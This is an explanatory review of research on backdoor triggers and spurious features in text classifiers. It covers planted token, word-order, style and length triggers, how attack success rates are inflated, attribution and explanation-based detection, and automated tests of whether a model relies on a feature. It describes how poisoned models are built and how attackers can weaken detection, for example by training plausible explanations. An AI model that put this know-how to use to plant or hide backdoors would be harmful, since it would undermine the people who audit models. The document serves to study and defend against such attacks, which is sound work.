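Inserting one word at a time also misses triggers that need two. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted three kinds of artificial feature in film reviews and in comments labelled for toxicity. In the simplest kind, one token determined the label. In the second, that token did so only if another token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. To teach the model these rules, they added altered examples equal to 20% of the original dataset. For the two-token rules, they also put single tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that neither token alone predicted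 the label.

To test whether the models relied on the planted tokens, the researchers inserted the tokens into test texts and set each label by the planted rule, regardless of what the text said. A model that ignores the tokens should get half of these labels right. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, while those trained on the altered data scored at least 99.7% with every rule. Averaged over the three rules, accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

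### Why rewritten text inflates success rates

Rewriting a review as poetry or in a biblical style may change its meaning, unlike adding "mb". A clean model, one without a backdoor, can then give the target label for reasons unrelated to poison. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, measured how often this happens by testing clean models on the rewritten texts. The first three columns of figures below come from their BERT results. The last column gives the difference as a share of the texts that the clean model had not assigned to the target label.

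| Trigger and dataset | Clean model | Poisoned model | Difference (points) | Share of what was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, SST-2 | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 | 100% |
| Sentence pattern, SST-2 | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 | 98% |
| Biblical style, SST-2 | 80.0% | 94.7% | 14.7 | 74% |
| Poetry style, SST-2 | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 | 68% |
| Poetry style, hate speech | 88.6% | 90.0% | 1.5 | 13% |

Shen and colleagues propose measuring a backdoor by the difference between the poisoned and clean models' success rates, and conclude that style triggers are much weaker than they seemed. The published success rates did overstate the effect, since most of the 93.4% for poetry would have occurred without any poison. But the clean model already gave the target label to 79.5% of the reviews, so the difference could not exceed 20.5 points. Of the remaining reviews, the poisoned model gave the target label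 to roughly two thirds, which is a substantial backdoor. On hate speech the style trigger had little effect by either measure.

The researchers give two reasons for the clean models' errors. Some rewritten texts are unlike anything in the training data, and they estimate this share at 21.1% for SST-2 in the poetry style. In other cases the rewriting changes the true label, so a prediction counted as an error is correct. One of their examples, from a set in which the poisoner wanted positive labels, reads "this is the great work of polanski". They do not count how often this happens.

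The clean model gave the target label to almost 80% of the rewritten texts, and their unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the main reason. A two-label classifier that cannot extract any useful information from a text should be wrong about half the time. The rewriting must have pushed many texts towards the target label, either by changing their meaning or through wording that the clean model already associated with that label. To isolate the trigger's effect, a researcher could have people relabel the rewritten texts and drop those whose meaning changed. Rewriting the same texts in a style that was never a trigger would then show the effect of paraphrasing alone.

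### Which words get the credit

Attribution methods score each word by its importance to the prediction. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a film review example in which the trigger is the common word "entirely". In a clean sentence, "brilliant" has most of the importance. When "entirely" is added, the importance shifts to that word. The link between the trigger and the prediction is stronger in poisoned models than in clean ones.

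The choice of method matters because different methods can rank words very differently for the same prediction by the same model. In a film-review sentence shown by Bastings and colleagues, one method ranks the name "eastwood" as the most important word, two rank it last and one puts it in the middle. A human reader can't tell which ranking is right, because the words a person would use to judge the review may not be the ones the model used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, therefore recommends planted features, because the researcher knows the model relies on them and can check whether a method finds them.

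Bastings and colleagues measured how many of the top-ranked words were ones they had planted, and how far down the ranking all the planted words could be found. Some of the most popular settings did badly even on simple rules, while a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well on BERT. Details such as whether a method starts from the scores or the probabilities could change the outcome. An owner who runs one method on a suspicious model and sees no odd word has learned little, unless that method has already found a planted word in a similar model.

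A classifier built on a text generator can also generate an explanation for its label. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) prompt the model for a label and a short summary of the reasons for it, then score how poorly the summary matches the input. The score is 1 minus the larger of two numbers: the share of the summary's content words that also occur in the input, and the summary's similarity to the closest clause of the input. A model that labels a positive review "negative" because it contains "mb" may have to cite faults that the review doesn't mention.

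The method doesn't require knowing the trigger. It needs only a small set of clean texts (256 in the tests) to establish which scores are normal for each predicted label. On two models with 7 billion parameters, five datasets and four kinds of attack, it separated triggered from clean inputs better than every other detector tested. The attackers in those tests poisoned only the labels. When the attacker also trained the model to give plausible explanations, detection got worse, and a longer series of checks recovered only part of the loss.

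### When the trigger is not a word

Attribution is harder when the trigger is a property of the whole text. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) studied models that gave the target label whenever the input reached a certain length. They trained one version of Gemma-3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to sort news items by topic but to label any text of at least 90 tokens "World". No word in such a text is suspicious, and removing any one word barely changes the text's length.

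As a check, Wen and colleagues first applied an attribution method to a model with the ordinary trigger "cf", and importance was concentrated on "cf", as expected. In the length-triggered model, importance was higher around the point where the text reached the threshold and in the words after it. This suggests that position matters, but someone who didn't already suspect length could easily conclude that the model relied on the last few words. The researchers treat the pattern only as a hint.

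They then kept the words the same but changed the position number that a language model receives with every token. For texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the threshold, they either added a constant to all the position numbers or multiplied them to space the tokens further apart.

| Change to the position numbers of short texts | Share labelled "World" |
|---|---|
| None | 24.2% |
| 40 or 80 added to each | 24.2% |
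| Multiplied by 2 | 81.7% |
| Multiplied by 3 | 100% |

About a quarter of the short texts get the label "World" anyway, since it is one of four topics. Stretching the text triggered the backdoor without adding any words, while shifting the whole text made no difference. In another test, adding 50 filler tokens that the model was set to ignore had no effect, whether before or after the text. The model therefore responds to the distances between the tokens it attends to, not to the length of the input.

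The stretching test is stronger evidence than a comparison of short and long articles, because different articles also differ in content. However, Wen and colleagues report results on the stretched texts only for the poisoned model, so some of the shift towards "World" could come from the unfamiliar spacing, although spacing alone would hardly explain the 100% result. Running the same texts through a matching model trained on clean data would make the evidence stronger.

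They did use a clean model for comparison when they trained a simple classifier at each layer of the network to tell long inputs from short ones. It succeeded in the early layers of both models. By layer 34, its AUROC had fallen to 0.90 in the clean model but was still 1.0 in the poisoned one, where the length information persisted all the way to the output. Because 0.90 is still high, finding length information in a late layer is not by itself a sign of poisoning.

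Wen and colleagues suggest that an owner who suspects such a trigger can write similar texts at many different lengths and watch for an abrupt change in the predictions. The lengths have to be close together, but the change may not be perfectly sharp. Some of their backdoors activated part of the time on inputs one token away from the threshold, so the results would resemble the response curve for a fading red square.

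### Testing reliance by removing a feature

Inserting a word or varying the length can only test a feature that someone already suspects. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for suspect features and the test of whether a model relies on them. It covers spurious features that occur naturally in the data, not planted triggers. Its main dataset is MNLI, in which each example has two sentences and the label records whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

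A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a short function that returns true or false for any text. The program removes duplicates and faulty code, then tests whether each pattern occurs with a label more often than expected by chance. A pattern must pass this test on two separate parts of the data. On MNLI, these steps reduced 625 proposals to ten.

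Like the z-score, the steps so far measure only correlation in the data. To test whether the classifier relies on the pattern, the program first checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often on examples that have the pattern but a different correct label. A second language model then edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a third checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by a large enough and statistically significant amount, the program counts the pattern as one that the classifier uses. People who checked 100 accepted edits found that 94 had kept the correct label.

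BERT used nine of the ten MNLI patterns and RoBERTa used six, although both were trained on the same data. Removing a large overlap in wording between the two sentences had the greatest effect, lowering the probability of "implies" by 15 points on average. Three patterns that BERT used, involving words such as "no" and "never", hardly affected RoBERTa.

The pattern with the strongest correlation failed the test on both models. It combined a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second, and the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when it was present. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a model does not necessarily rely on a strong correlation. The three patterns that BERT used and RoBERTa did not are better evidence for this conclusion, because their measured effect on RoBERTa was close to zero. Removing the "always" and "never" pattern lowered the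 probability by an average of 7.4 points, about as much as removing negations (7.9 points), which passed the test. The "always" and "never" pattern occurs in only 1% of the contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

On film reviews, the program found patterns such as "contains a strongly negative adjective", with odds ratios averaging about 5. It could test five of them on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and BERT appeared to use none. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the label records. But the result doesn't show that BERT ignores these words, because the edits also had to preserve the sentiment. If an edit replaces "superb" with another word of praise, the prediction should stay the same even in a model that relies heavily on words of praise.

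A classifier can rely on a feature without that feature being spurious. In a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, both models relied on all ten patterns when the edits could remove several at once. Removing religious keywords lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 percentage points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67. Relying on religious keywords is a clear fault in a moderation system, but insults are a good reason to call a comment toxic.

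The method can find only patterns that a short piece of code can detect, such as a rare word or a length, but not a biblical style. One of the ten MNLI patterns compared the lengths of the two sentences. A planted word like "mb" would make it harder to check whether the model relies on the pattern. The first check needs examples that have the pattern but a different label, and the poisoned film reviews contain almost none for "mb". An owner would have to create them by inserting "mb" into positive reviews that the model has not seen.
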